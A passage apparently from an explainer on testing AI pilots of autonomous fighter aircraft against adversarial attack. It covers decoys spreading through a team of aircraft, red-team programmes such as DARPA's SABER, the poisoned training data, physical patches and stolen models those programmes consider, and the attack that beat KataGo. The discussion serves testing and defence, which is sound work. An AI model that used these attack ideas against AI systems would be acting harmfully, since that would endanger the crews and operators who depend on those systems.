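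This problem is worse for hidden behaviour, because crews can't build trust in a reserve policy they have never flown with. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who runs operations at the experimental unit, said that exercises such as Emerald Flag build "intangibles like trust", according to Trevithick and Altman.

### A problem that spreads through a team

Copies of a policy normally receive different inputs, which gives a fleet some protection, but aircraft can lose that protection when they work as a team. If four aircraft share one picture of the battle, an enemy who plants a false target in one aircraft's sensors may get it into the inputs of all four.

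Imani and Lan argued in 2026 that a local disruption can spread through a team in this way. Suppose four aircraft divide four targets among themselves, and the one responsible for the nearest target is chasing a decoy. The other three leave that target alone because the plan assigns it to the first aircraft. None of the three has a fault or has received false sensor data, but an enemy aircraft is now approaching unwatched. If one of them notices and takes over the target, it leaves its own uncovered, and the team may spend the next minute reassigning targets.

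Two Furies flew together in October, so how far aircraft should trust each other's reports is now a practical question. An owner can have each aircraft check shared reports against its own sensors, or ignore any target that only one aircraft can see. Either rule would stop some decoys, but it would also lose the main advantage of sharing, which is that one aircraft can warn the rest about something they can't see.

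### Attacking your own AI pilot first

The owner can look for exploits before the enemy does, and starts with better access to the software. Browne and colleagues want the Air Force to keep every autonomous fighter in development until it has withstood hostile tactics in realistic conditions. They also wanted it to buy only enough early aircraft for experiments. The Air Force has instead ordered both types into production, so any flaw that testers find from now on may already be in a growing fleet.

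DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme is meant to produce AI pilots that can fight as a team beyond visual range. Part of its aim is to build simulation models that estimate their own uncertainty and improve as flight data come in, which addresses the officers' complaint about simulators that contain only what their makers know. Another DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a red team that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The attacks under consideration include poisoned training data, physical patches and stolen models. There is no known public record of how well AIR's pilots fight or what SABER's red team has managed to break. SABER's results would be useful to an enemy, so the lack of published results is little evidence of whether the red team has found weaknesses.

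A red team can miss flaws, as KataGo's nine rounds of attack and retraining showed. It will probably do better if it includes people who didn't build the AI pilot and don't share its developers' idea of a sensible tactic, since no sensible Go player would have tried the attack that beat KataGo. Fighter pilots who get credit for exposing the AI pilot's flaws might find different ones from those a trained adversarial policy finds, and could tell the engineers which of the policy's tactics a real aircraft could use and survive.

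Thorough hostile testing also gives the owner a record of every weakness found, including those it hasn't fixed yet. Engineers, test pilots and at least two software companies may need to see parts of that record, and a spy who copied it would save an enemy years of observing the aircraft.
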